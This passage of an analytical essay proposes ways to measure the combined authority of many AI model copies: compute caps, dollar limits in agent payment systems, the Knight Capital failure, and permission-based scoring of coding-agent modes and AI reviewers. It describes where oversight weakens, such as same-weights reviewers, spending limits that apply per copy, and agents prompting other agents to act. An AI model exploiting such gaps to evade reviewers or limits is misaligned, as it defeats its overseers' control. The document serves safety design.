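For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations. If this held without limit, anyone with enough chips could make an old model perform much like a new one.

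More recent data suggests that it doesn't. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared public test results for models trained with different amounts of compute. He did the work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose governance team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, though the post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. His two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2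 orders of magnitude.

Both numbers fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023. The 1.4 also nearly matches Ord's rule, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4, but Ord's rule draws on the same study, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for operations, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token.

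Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period he studied, although on most tests that number has grown over time. The benefit of extra tokens also depended on the task. He compared two models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

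These plateaus don't reassure me much about total authority. The data covers single runs, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that he didn't study repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and the best is selected. A large number of copies makes this possible, and it should work best where success is easy to recognize. For example, a copy trying to break into a bank's system can tell whether it got in. As an example of what combining attempts can do, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* a technique that repeatedly merges a model's candidate solutions, which brought a small open model with 4 billion parameters level with OpenAI's much better resourced o3-mini.

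### How a fixed cap drifts

A cap on compute also becomes looser over time, because engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

work allowed after t years = work allowed today × gᵗ.

If efficiency triples every year, the same compute can do 3² = 9 times the work after two years. If it grows sixfold every year, the same compute can do 6² = 36 times the work. Suppose a regulator caps the payments company at the compute that its 20,000 copies use now. Two years later, that compute would run 180,000 copies in the first case and 720,000 in the second. With unchanged refund limits, they could pay out $1.8 billion or $7.2 billion a day. To prevent any growth, the regulator would have to cut the cap to a ninth or a thirty-sixth of its original level.

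Nobody knows g with any precision. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates, all around a factor of three or four per year.

The sixfold figure cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As a direct check on its result, that paper compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level of capability, and estimated progress at 16× to 60× per year, depending on how it combined the levels.

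Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature on how much more work the same compute can do each year, and found error bars from 1.1 to 300 times. Its author guesses 10 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, a fixed compute cap would allow between 4 and 2,500 times as much work after two years.

Most of these estimates concern the compute needed to *train* a model to a given level, but a cap on running copies depends on the compute needed to *use* one. The best evidence on that comes from prices. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profits. One of the three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is meant to exclude both effects by covering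 only open models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about threefold a year. I would give that estimate the most weight for a cap on running copies, though it comes from only one study.

The drift could also be slower than past trends suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from the growth of compute itself, because some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. According to Epoch's summary of the experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As training budgets grew, the increasing gains from this one invention would have looked like the result of a series of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes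 that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if compute hadn't grown.

This would help a regulator who froze both training and inference compute. It would help less if the cap covered only running copies, because developers could keep increasing their training budgets. The experiments also stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³.

A cap on inference compute alone would encourage developers to use more compute for training. They can train a smaller model for longer than usual, which takes more compute at the start but less for each token afterward. Ruiloba Portilla finds that they already do this, with models shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that a standard formula recommends.

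Better hardware adds to the drift if the cap is set in H100 equivalents. That unit measures 8-bit operations, but running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, each H100 equivalent could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, even without better algorithms.

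### The case for compute

Despite these problems, compute has advantages that few other metrics share. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, house and power. Operations can be added up across firms without double counting. A regulator can set a limit on compute before anything goes wrong, and that limit will constrain the number of copies of a system even if nobody knows what the copies are doing.

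Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how the organization tracks large data centers from satellite images and building permits. Chips also seem to be a constraint at the moment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, a limit on chips would reduce the number of copies at work rather than just leave machines idle. But total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

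Training is harder to hide than inference. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but Forethought's paper points out that developers can spread inference over many sites. The payments company's 20 billion tokens a day are about 0.1 percent of what Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2025, so its copies might need around 500 H100s, too few to pick out from a satellite image. Training may also become easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

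Cloud companies can more easily notice unusual use because they know how much compute each customer rents. Goemans and colleagues consider whether these companies could watch for sudden increases in inference, such as those caused by someone searching for software vulnerabilities. They doubt that such misuse would need enough compute to stand out from ordinary use, and think the signal would be more useful combined with others, such as an automated check for dangerous content.

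### What compute leaves out

Goemans and colleagues also explain why a model can become more capable without changing its weights. Besides longer thinking, they describe "systems gain", which comes from giving a model tools, better instructions or a program that coordinates several copies of it (often called scaffolding). Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues use "asset gain" for improvements from restricted resources, such as classified data or specialized hardware, and cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

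A compute cap accounts for some of what scaffolding adds, since several copies working together use more tokens than one. But it counts only the extra compute, which may be small compared with what the tools make possible. Also, once someone has worked out a good scaffolding design, others can use it without repeating the experiments that produced it.

Critics could reply that the underlying model still sets the limit, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of inference. This is a good reason to track training compute. However, Goemans and colleagues respond that more people can cause harm as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require a frontier model.

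A more basic problem is that access can change while capability and compute stay the same. Suppose the payments company gives one copy the password for wire transfers, with no second approval. Reading an instruction and sending $1 million might take 2,000 tokens, about a ten-billionth of OpenAI's estimated daily output in 2025. A copy that summarizes complaints all day could easily use 500 times as many tokens, though the worst it could do is write a bad summary.

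## Measuring by money

Dollars have a clear advantage over compute because some powers, such as the power to wire $1 million, come with a dollar figure. Dollars can also be added across copies, and every company already has people who track them. But a dollar figure for a group of copies can mean several things, which don't always give the same amount.

### Four dollar figures for the same copies

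*Running cost* is what a firm pays to keep the copies working. Most of it goes to compute, so it has the same faults as a measure that compute has, and it falls quickly as prices drop. *Assets held* are the money and property in accounts the copies control. The *spending limit* is the most the copies may spend or move in a given time. *Possible loss* is the largest loss they could cause to anyone, by any means.

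Suppose a retailer runs 50,000 copies of a model as purchasing assistants. Each costs $2 a day to run and may spend up to $200 a day from a prepaid account holding $1,000. Another copy works in the finance department. It also costs $2 a day to run and may spend up to $200 a day on a company card, but the bank accepts its signature on transfers from the retailer's $2 billion treasury.

| Figure | 50,000 purchasing copies | One treasury copy |
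|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $100,000 a day | $2 a day |
| Assets held | $50 million | None in its own accounts |
| Spending limit | $10 million a day | $200 a day |
| Possible loss in a day | $10 million if the limits hold | About $2 billion |

The purchasing copies look far more powerful than the treasury copy when measured by running cost, assets or spending limit, but the treasury copy is 200 times as powerful as all of them together when measured by possible loss. Adding it to a tally of spending limits raises the total by only 0.002 percent, from $10,000,000 to $10,000,200, because its signature appears in the bank's records and not in the payment settings. An accountant who knew about the signature could add the $2 billion by hand, but she would have to learn about it from a source other than the tally.

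Possible loss is the closest of these figures to authority, and also the hardest to work out. For money that the copies move themselves, a rough bound is

possible loss ≤ the smaller of M and r × t,

where M is the money within reach, r is the fastest rate at which the copies can move it, and t is the time until somebody stops them. If the purchasing copies go wrong and nobody notices for three days, they can spend $30 million. If nobody notices for a week, they can empty their accounts, which hold $50 million. The treasury copy might need only one transfer, so stopping it an hour later would achieve nothing.

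### How payment systems limit agents

Firms that build tools for AI agents to make payments have had to decide what a spending limit should apply to. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets the narrowest limit, which covers a single purchase. When a ChatGPT user buys something, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor along with a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time. The processor returns a single-use token.

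The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed authorizations called mandates. Users approve the exact purchase if they are present. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions, and the agent later fills in the purchase and signs it with its own key. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $200 at one merchant within an hour. For repeated purchases, the user can set a budget, and whoever checks a payment must refuse it if it would bring total spending under that mandate over the budget.

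AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to make these checks, even when a language model handles the rest of the conversation, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. This precaution is sensible because a limit that a model enforces on itself depends on the model's willingness to enforce it.

Other systems limit payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. *Agents that transact* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a system in which the infrastructure enforces the limits and the agent pays websites without interrupting its work. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes the limit as an optional budget for one session, and its examples use $100 for one or two hours. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, lets users limit spending per call and per session, and its agents can't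 change those limits. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, limits spending from wallets, with a default of 100 USDC a month. The payments provider Dakota offers a cap on an agent's total payments to all recipients under a mandate.

| System | What one limit covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One purchase |
| AP2 | One payment, or all payments under one mandate |
| AWS | One payment session |
| Coinbase | One call or one session |
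| Circle | One wallet, per transaction, day, week and month |
| Dakota | One agent's mandate, over all payees |

None of these limits applies to the combined spending of all copies of a model. If the retailer opened an hour-long AWS session with a $100 budget for each of its 50,000 copies, the copies could spend $5 million in that hour without any session exceeding its budget. Under Circle's default, 50,000 wallets could move about $5 million a month. AWS offers dashboards that show transactions across agents and sessions, which would help the retailer see its total spending but wouldn't block any payments.

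One reason for the gap is that payment firms track wallets, sessions and mandates, and may not know which model is behind them. AP2's payment mandate has fields for the merchant, the amount, the payment method and the date, but not for the model. The current specification also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, although a total would matter a great deal when one agent hands out work to many others.

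Developers can add new kinds of constraint to AP2, so someone could write one that names the model. Keeping a running total of spending would be harder. Suppose $200 remains under a shared ceiling and two copies each try to spend all of it through different payment processors. Both payments will go through unless the processors check the same ledger and that ledger reserves the money for the first request. To cover every copy of a model, competing payment firms would have to share a ledger, or the developer would have to run one for them.

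A spending limit also covers only the payments that are checked against it. Circle warns that its rules don't cancel existing allowances, which let another party withdraw tokens from a wallet. That party can keep withdrawing outside Circle's checks, so more money may be able to leave the wallet than the limit allows. For new allowances, Circle counts the full amount toward the limit as soon as the agent submits the approval. Dakota also counts scheduled payments that haven't gone out yet. Both are good practice for a measure of authority, because they count the power to take money before anyone uses it.

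### A total limit for stockbrokers

The closest working precedent for a total cap comes from the stock market. In November 2010 the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). According to SEC guidance, these brokers must also reject individual orders outside appropriate limits on price or size.

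Matrix Executions (2022), a broker's account of its own controls, shows how a total limit works in practice. The firm sets a maximum daily value for each client entity. Once the client reaches it, the system rejects any order that would increase the total, and the limit starts afresh the next trading day. The test for each new order is roughly

value already counted today + value of the new order ≤ the client's limit.

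This limit applies to the client as a whole, so unlike a per-copy limit, it gives a client that runs 1,000 copies of a trading program no higher limit than a client that runs one. The check takes place before the order reaches the market. With few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so the client can't loosen them.

The rule works because orders have to pass through brokers. The copies of a model may act through thousands of firms' systems, with no single point that all their transactions pass through. Even in the stock market the total is incomplete, since each broker sets its own thresholds and a customer who trades through three brokers has three limits. Still, a firm that makes all its copies pay through one gateway could apply the same test to their combined spending.

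### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program, but a technician missed one server, which still held an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop and never retested the function.

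When the market opened, the eighth server received orders carrying the flag and kept sending trades for them. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

The SEC's description of the limits is the most useful part for anyone designing a cap. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to the program that sent the orders, so passing the limit didn't stop them. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. At a steady rate of $148 million a minute, they would have passed it in less than a second.

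Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. At the average rate, Knight took on another $740 million of positions for every five minutes they spent investigating. With machines this fast, a limit has to block the action, because even an attentive person will react too late.

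Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, according to the SEC's announcement of the case. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. An update meant to repair a model's weights could likewise spread a fault, but to far more copies.

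Knight's case also shows why a legal duty to have a total limit isn't enough. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A better test would have been to send the system orders it should refuse and see whether it refused them.

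The amount of money moved also differs from the amount lost. Knight lost about 7 percent of the combined value of its unwanted positions, because the shares still had value. If the treasury copy wired the retailer's $2 billion to a thief, the whole amount could be lost. That transfer would be less than a third the size of Knight's positions, but the loss could be more than four times as large as Knight's.

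### What money misses

The $460 million excludes the effects on everyone else trading that morning, some of whom got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Copies can influence what other people do with their money without spending anything themselves. Suppose 100,000 savers each follow a copy's advice to put $20,000 into the same bad fund. The copies have directed $2 billion, as much as the retailer's whole treasury, but their spending limits add up to zero. A firm could count the savings of everyone the copies advise, but it would also have to estimate how many people follow the advice, because the total would greatly overstate the copies' authority if most people ignored them.

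A budget also fails to measure access that costs little or nothing to use. A copy that can delete a hospital's drug records needs no money to do so, and a copy with a list of customers' medical bills can send them to strangers for a fraction of a cent. Possible loss would include both outcomes if somebody put a price on them. But the prices would depend on debatable assumptions, especially for the medical bills, because no payment would make them private again. Harms with no market price therefore need their own entries on the outcome list, described in words, even if an insurer also wants a dollar estimate.

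Even for ordinary payments, a dollar limit doesn't account for whether the money can be recovered. Under OpenAI's specification, the merchant and its processor still handle refunds and chargebacks (reversals of card payments), so a mistaken purchase can go through the usual process. Stablecoin transfers usually have no equivalent, and the sender may have to rely on the recipient to return the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an initial version built around cards, with real-time bank transfers and digital currencies planned for later. If an agent's owner moved a $200 budget from a card to one of those methods, the agent would have the same budget, but the owner would be less likely to recover a mistaken payment.

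A firm could partly solve this by keeping two totals, one for dollars it can recover within its stated time and cost, and one for dollars it can't. At the payments company, refunds would go into the recoverable total and wire transfers into the other. The recoverable total would still need a ceiling, because the company could run out of cash while waiting for the money to come back. The right ceiling would change with the company's finances, since it depends on how much cash the company can go without and for how long.

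### Dollar thresholds in law

Laws can also use dollars to define how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, which must arise from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

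One advantage of the threshold is that people who disagree about whether $1 billion is the right number can usually agree on whether a loss was closer to $10 million or $10 billion. It also applies to the outcome, so a developer can't get around it by running fewer copies or using less compute. The law has a separate count of people, which avoids putting a price on deaths and suggests that its drafters didn't want to base the definition on dollars alone.

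The $1 billion threshold works less well as a test of whether an outcome is irreversible. A theft that emptied the retailer's treasury would exceed it at once. The 50,000 purchasing copies, spending at their limit, would need more than 100 days to reach it, and lawyers could dispute whether 100 days of purchases were a single incident. Knight's loss was less than half the threshold and would probably fall outside the definition at any amount, because it was accidental. $200 million in a day could ruin the payments company but is only a fifth of the threshold.

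The $1 billion threshold is still reasonable for a state law on catastrophes, which shouldn't have to cover the failure of one mid-sized company. But a firm can't use it as its own line between acceptable and unacceptable authority. "More than $1 billion leaves in a day" is a clear entry on an outcome list, though the list also needs to state who would bear the loss and how much of it they could recover in time.

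## Measuring by permissions

Deleting a hospital's drug records takes access but hardly any money or compute, so a measure based on permissions can include powers that a measure based on budgets would leave out. It can also count a power before it is used. When the payments company gives a copy a login for wire transfers, the login appears in the company's records before the first wire goes out. However, a long list of permissions is difficult to turn into a number.

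### The table of rights

Computer scientists often write permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a user or a program, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that user or program may do to that resource. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives an example with two running programs, Sam and Joe. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe run Code and read Data.

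| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | run | read |

Sam and Joe have two entries each, so a simple count gives them the same score. But in this example, the owner of a file may give anyone, including itself, the right to read, write or run it. Sam can therefore add six rights to its own row at any time, and can also remove both of Joe's. Joe can't gain more rights to these files without Sam's help.

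The count also depends on how the table is laid out. If the payments company splits its disputes database into 50 parts, each copy has 50 times as many entries for that database but can't do anything new. If the company adds a copy with the same six rights as the other 20,000, the count rises by six, but the list of reachable outcomes may stay the same.

One permission can grant as much authority as hundreds of others. Chen and colleagues found that the right to run general commands on a computer lets a coding agent work with files, databases, networks and software releases. A firm could remove 40 narrow permissions, grant this one, and report that it had cut the agent's permissions by 39.

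### Settings and effective permission

Settings describe what someone meant to allow, but a forgotten access right can let a copy do more. *Effective permission* is what a holder can bring about by any available route.

Chen and colleagues measured this gap in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Gemini CLI and OpenCode both have a mode called Plan, a name that suggests the agent can think about changes but not make them. In Gemini CLI, switching from the default mode to Plan reduces the outcomes the agent can reach from 552 to 76, because Plan removes the tool for running commands. In OpenCode, the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan as in the ordinary Build mode, because Plan restricts one way of editing files but leaves other ways to get the same results. Anyone who scored the two products by the names of their modes would treat two very different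 levels of authority as equal.

### How AuthorityLens measures authority

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from outcomes. Their framework, AuthorityLens, uses a list of 599 outcomes that matter for coding agents. The largest groups are files and content (146 outcomes), the environments programs run in (107), and software development and delivery (99). The rest concern computers, networks and services (83), business applications and records (62), identity and access (57), and data systems (45).

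Each entry describes a result and the conditions for counting it. Deleting a file counts only if the right file disappears and the files around it remain. Replacing a password or key counts only if the new one works and the old one stops working. Because the entries don't name a required tool, the same list can be used for products with different tools.

The researchers inspected the source code of a fixed version of each product and tested the operations in simulated environments with made-up data and passwords. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants sufficient to bring it about. A participant can be the person using the product, the AI assistant that does the work, or an AI reviewer that approves requests. This produced 7,787 records across 13 configurations of the three products.

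Three measures follow from these groups. The first, reach, is the share of the 599 outcomes that have at least one sufficient group.

The second is the average number of participants who must take part. For each outcome within reach, take the size of its smallest sufficient group, then

average participation = sum of those sizes ÷ number of outcomes within reach.

The third is each participant's own authority. For each outcome, let d be the size of the smallest sufficient group that includes the participant. Then

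participant's authority = (sum of 1/d over all outcomes) ÷ 599,

where outcomes that the participant can't help bring about add zero. A participant therefore earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and 1/3 if it needs two.

Codex shows how the numbers work. In its Ask mode, a person approves requests that go beyond the assistant's normal limits. The assistant can bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and 279 with the person's approval, and the last two are out of reach. So

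- reach = 597/599 = 0.997
- average participation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467
- assistant's authority = (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764
- user's authority = (279/2)/599 = 0.233.

The two participants' scores happen to add up to 0.997 here, but they aren't shares of a fixed total. This matters when a model runs as many copies. The Shapley value, a standard index from game theory, does divide a fixed total. If any one of 100 copies can delete a file alone, each copy's Shapley value is 1/100, even though adding the other 99 doesn't stop the first from deleting the file. The score that Chen and colleagues use gives each copy full credit.

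The score counts only each participant's best opportunity. Suppose an assistant can make a change by two routes, one that needs one reviewer and another that needs two. The assistant scores 1/2, rather than the average of 1/2 and 1/3, because it can still use the easier route when a stricter one exists.

The framework also covers every state a configuration allows, so a reviewer who works only on weekdays wouldn't count as a necessary participant in the payments company's large batches of refunds.

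### Results for 13 configurations

The table shows how many of the 599 outcomes need one, two or three participants in each configuration. Two pairs of configurations have identical figures, so each pair shares a row. "Review" means that Gemini CLI's optional AI reviewer is on.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Out of reach | Assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.764 |
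| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default + Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo + Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.468 |
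| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan + Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.071 |

Switching Codex from Ask mode to Full Access mode raises the number of outcomes within reach only from 597 to 599, but the assistant can then bring about all of them alone, up from 53 percent in Ask mode. Counting only the outcomes within reach would show a rise of 0.3 percent and miss nearly all of the switch's effect.

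Gemini CLI's Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes also have the same reach of 552 outcomes, but a person has to confirm 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and only seven in Yolo. Turning on the AI reviewer leaves reach unchanged but adds a necessary participant to every outcome except 11 that finish before the review. In Yolo, this reduces the assistant's authority from 0.916 to 0.468.

Reviewers can have power of their own. Codex's Auto mode replaces the person with an AI reviewer called Guardian. Its settings describe it as read-only, but this label covers files, not everything a program can affect. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that Guardian could bring about alone. Of these, 104 were reads, and 27 changed something, such as a terminal's settings or the state of an open database transaction. Guardian's authority is therefore (134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457, about twice that of the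 person it replaces.

### Replication and separation

Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects that adding an agent to a system can have. *Replication* adds a participant who can do alone what another could already do alone, as when the payments company adds a second copy that can issue refunds. *Separation* adds a participant whose agreement or contribution becomes necessary, as when the company requires a second copy to approve each refund.

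Suppose copy A can bring about a single outcome, and the company adds a second copy, B.

| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient groups | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works alone | {A} | 1 | none |
| B can also do it alone | {A}, {B} | 1 | 1 |
| B must approve what A does | {A, B} | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An organization chart would show two agents in both of the last two rows, and B might be labeled a "reviewer" in both. Job titles are unreliable evidence of authority. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose role is to look through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini CLI has an Investigator that scores 0.115 without the AI reviewer, and a help agent that scores zero. Codex's assistant can start further assistants, and those that inherit its permissions get the same score as it does, which is 0.764 in Ask and Auto and 1.000 in Full Access.

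Copying an assistant doesn't raise the score of any existing participant, and it raises reach only if some outcome requires several copies. None of the 597 outcomes within reach in Codex's Ask mode requires more than one assistant. A company that ran 20,000 assistants would therefore get the same figures as a company that ran one, even though it would have 20,000 places where something could go wrong and its assistants could do far more damage in an hour.

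The fix is to include quantities in the outcome list, as the payments company's list does with "refund more than $1 million in one day". Without such entries, the list can measure what kind of power a model has, but not how much.

### Scoring a whole model

AuthorityLens counts every reviewer as a separate participant, but a measure of total authority has to count an assistant and a reviewer as one holder if they run on the same model weights.

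Chen and colleagues don't merge copies in this way, but their counts are enough to do the calculation. Suppose that the assistant and the reviewer in Auto mode ran the same model. The merged holder could bring about the assistant's 318 outcomes, plus the 279 that need both of them, without anyone else. Its authority would be

(318 + 279)/599 = 597/599 = 0.997.

With a human reviewer, the model's score stays at 0.764.

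| Who reviews requests in Codex | Outcomes the model can bring about alone | Model's authority |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 318 | 0.764 |
| A copy of the same model | 597 | 0.997 |
| Nobody (Full Access) | 599 | 1.000 |

On this measure, a reviewer that runs the same model counts almost the same as no reviewer. The 0.997 is a hypothetical figure for Codex, because Chen and colleagues report that Guardian uses a dedicated review model. If that model has different weights, a boundary around a single weights file makes the two models separate systems. If it is a fine-tuned version of the assistant's model, a boundary around the whole model family would make them one system.

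The same calculation for Gemini CLI gives a less extreme result where a person is still involved. Merging the assistant and the AI reviewer raises the score from 0.468 back to 0.916 in Yolo mode with review, but only from 0.338 to 0.527 in Default mode with review, because a person still has to confirm 473 outcomes.

A company can sensibly keep an AI reviewer that shares the assistant's weights and still leave it out when calculating how much authority the model has. A second copy with different instructions and a fresh view of the request will probably catch some ordinary mistakes, even though copies of one model tend to err together. But it gives much less protection against a flaw in the weights or a thief who can instruct every copy.

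### When a right can spread

All these scores assume that permissions stay fixed, but some permissions let their holder change who has access to what. A copy might create new accounts, invite another agent into a project or hand over part of its own access. A useful measure would then have to include every permission the copy could eventually obtain.

Harrison and colleagues modeled a system as a table of rights and a set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a few basic operations, which can add or remove a right or create or destroy a row or column. They call a system "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacks it.

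They proved that this question is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The proof builds a table of rights that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and the rights in it record the symbol on that square. Commands change the rights as the machine would change the symbols, and they add a row whenever the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict this for every machine, none can always predict whether the right will appear.

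Harrison and colleagues stress that the result leaves room for algorithms that can check one system or a whole class of them, and they give two such cases. In the first, every command carries out only one basic operation. This restriction is unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. In the second, no command can create anything. An algorithm can then always answer the question, but in the worst case it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

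Other restrictions are more practical. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara dispute what they call the myth that the question is undecidable for any system in which owners decide who gets access. They give an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, a well-known example of such a system. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so an input twice as large takes about eight times as long. The take-grant model, an even simpler scheme, can be checked in time proportional to the size of the system, but it is less flexible because it gives little control over which rights one holder passes to another.

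In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li identified two errors in the 1976 paper, but the general question remains undecidable. One error was in the proof about systems with one operation per command, which wrongly assumed that analysts could ignore commands that remove rights. Tripunitara and Li repaired that proof. The other error concerned a version of the question about one particular resource. They showed that this version is also undecidable, as is the question of whether a named user can ever obtain a named right to a named resource. The payments company would want to ask this last question, for example about its complaints copies and the login for wire transfers.

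The company can avoid the problem by not letting its copies create accounts or grant rights. The table then changes only when a person changes it. If the copies need to pass on some rights, the company can still forbid them to create anything, write down every rule for passing on rights, and apply the rules until they add nothing new. With four kinds of access, 50 resources and six possible rights, the table has room for only 1,200 entries, so this ends after at most 1,200 additions. Ignoring removals of rights keeps the check simple, but it means the result may include too many rights, though never too few.

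This method works because the table has a fixed size. If one copy can create accounts that create further accounts, the table can grow without limit. The rights to create new participants and to grant access therefore need much more weight than an ordinary entry. Sam's two entries were worth more than Joe's for the same reason.

### Influence between agents

Agents can also use each other's permissions without obtaining them. A copy that can't send a wire transfer may be able to write the note that leads another copy to send one. The traditional rule of least privilege gives each user only the permissions its task requires. It doesn't prevent this, because every permission in the chain may be necessary for some user's task.

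Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a graph that shows such chains. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The agents must have a point of contact, either because the first can write to something that the second reads or because the two can send each other messages. And the *span* between them must reach a threshold that the company chooses. Span measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

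span = s × 2^−(2D + 1),

where s is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources, and D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both. The whole company has depth 0, its divisions have depth 1, and so on. The span shrinks by a factor of four with each extra level. For two agents that meet through a shared resource, the measure takes the largest span between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

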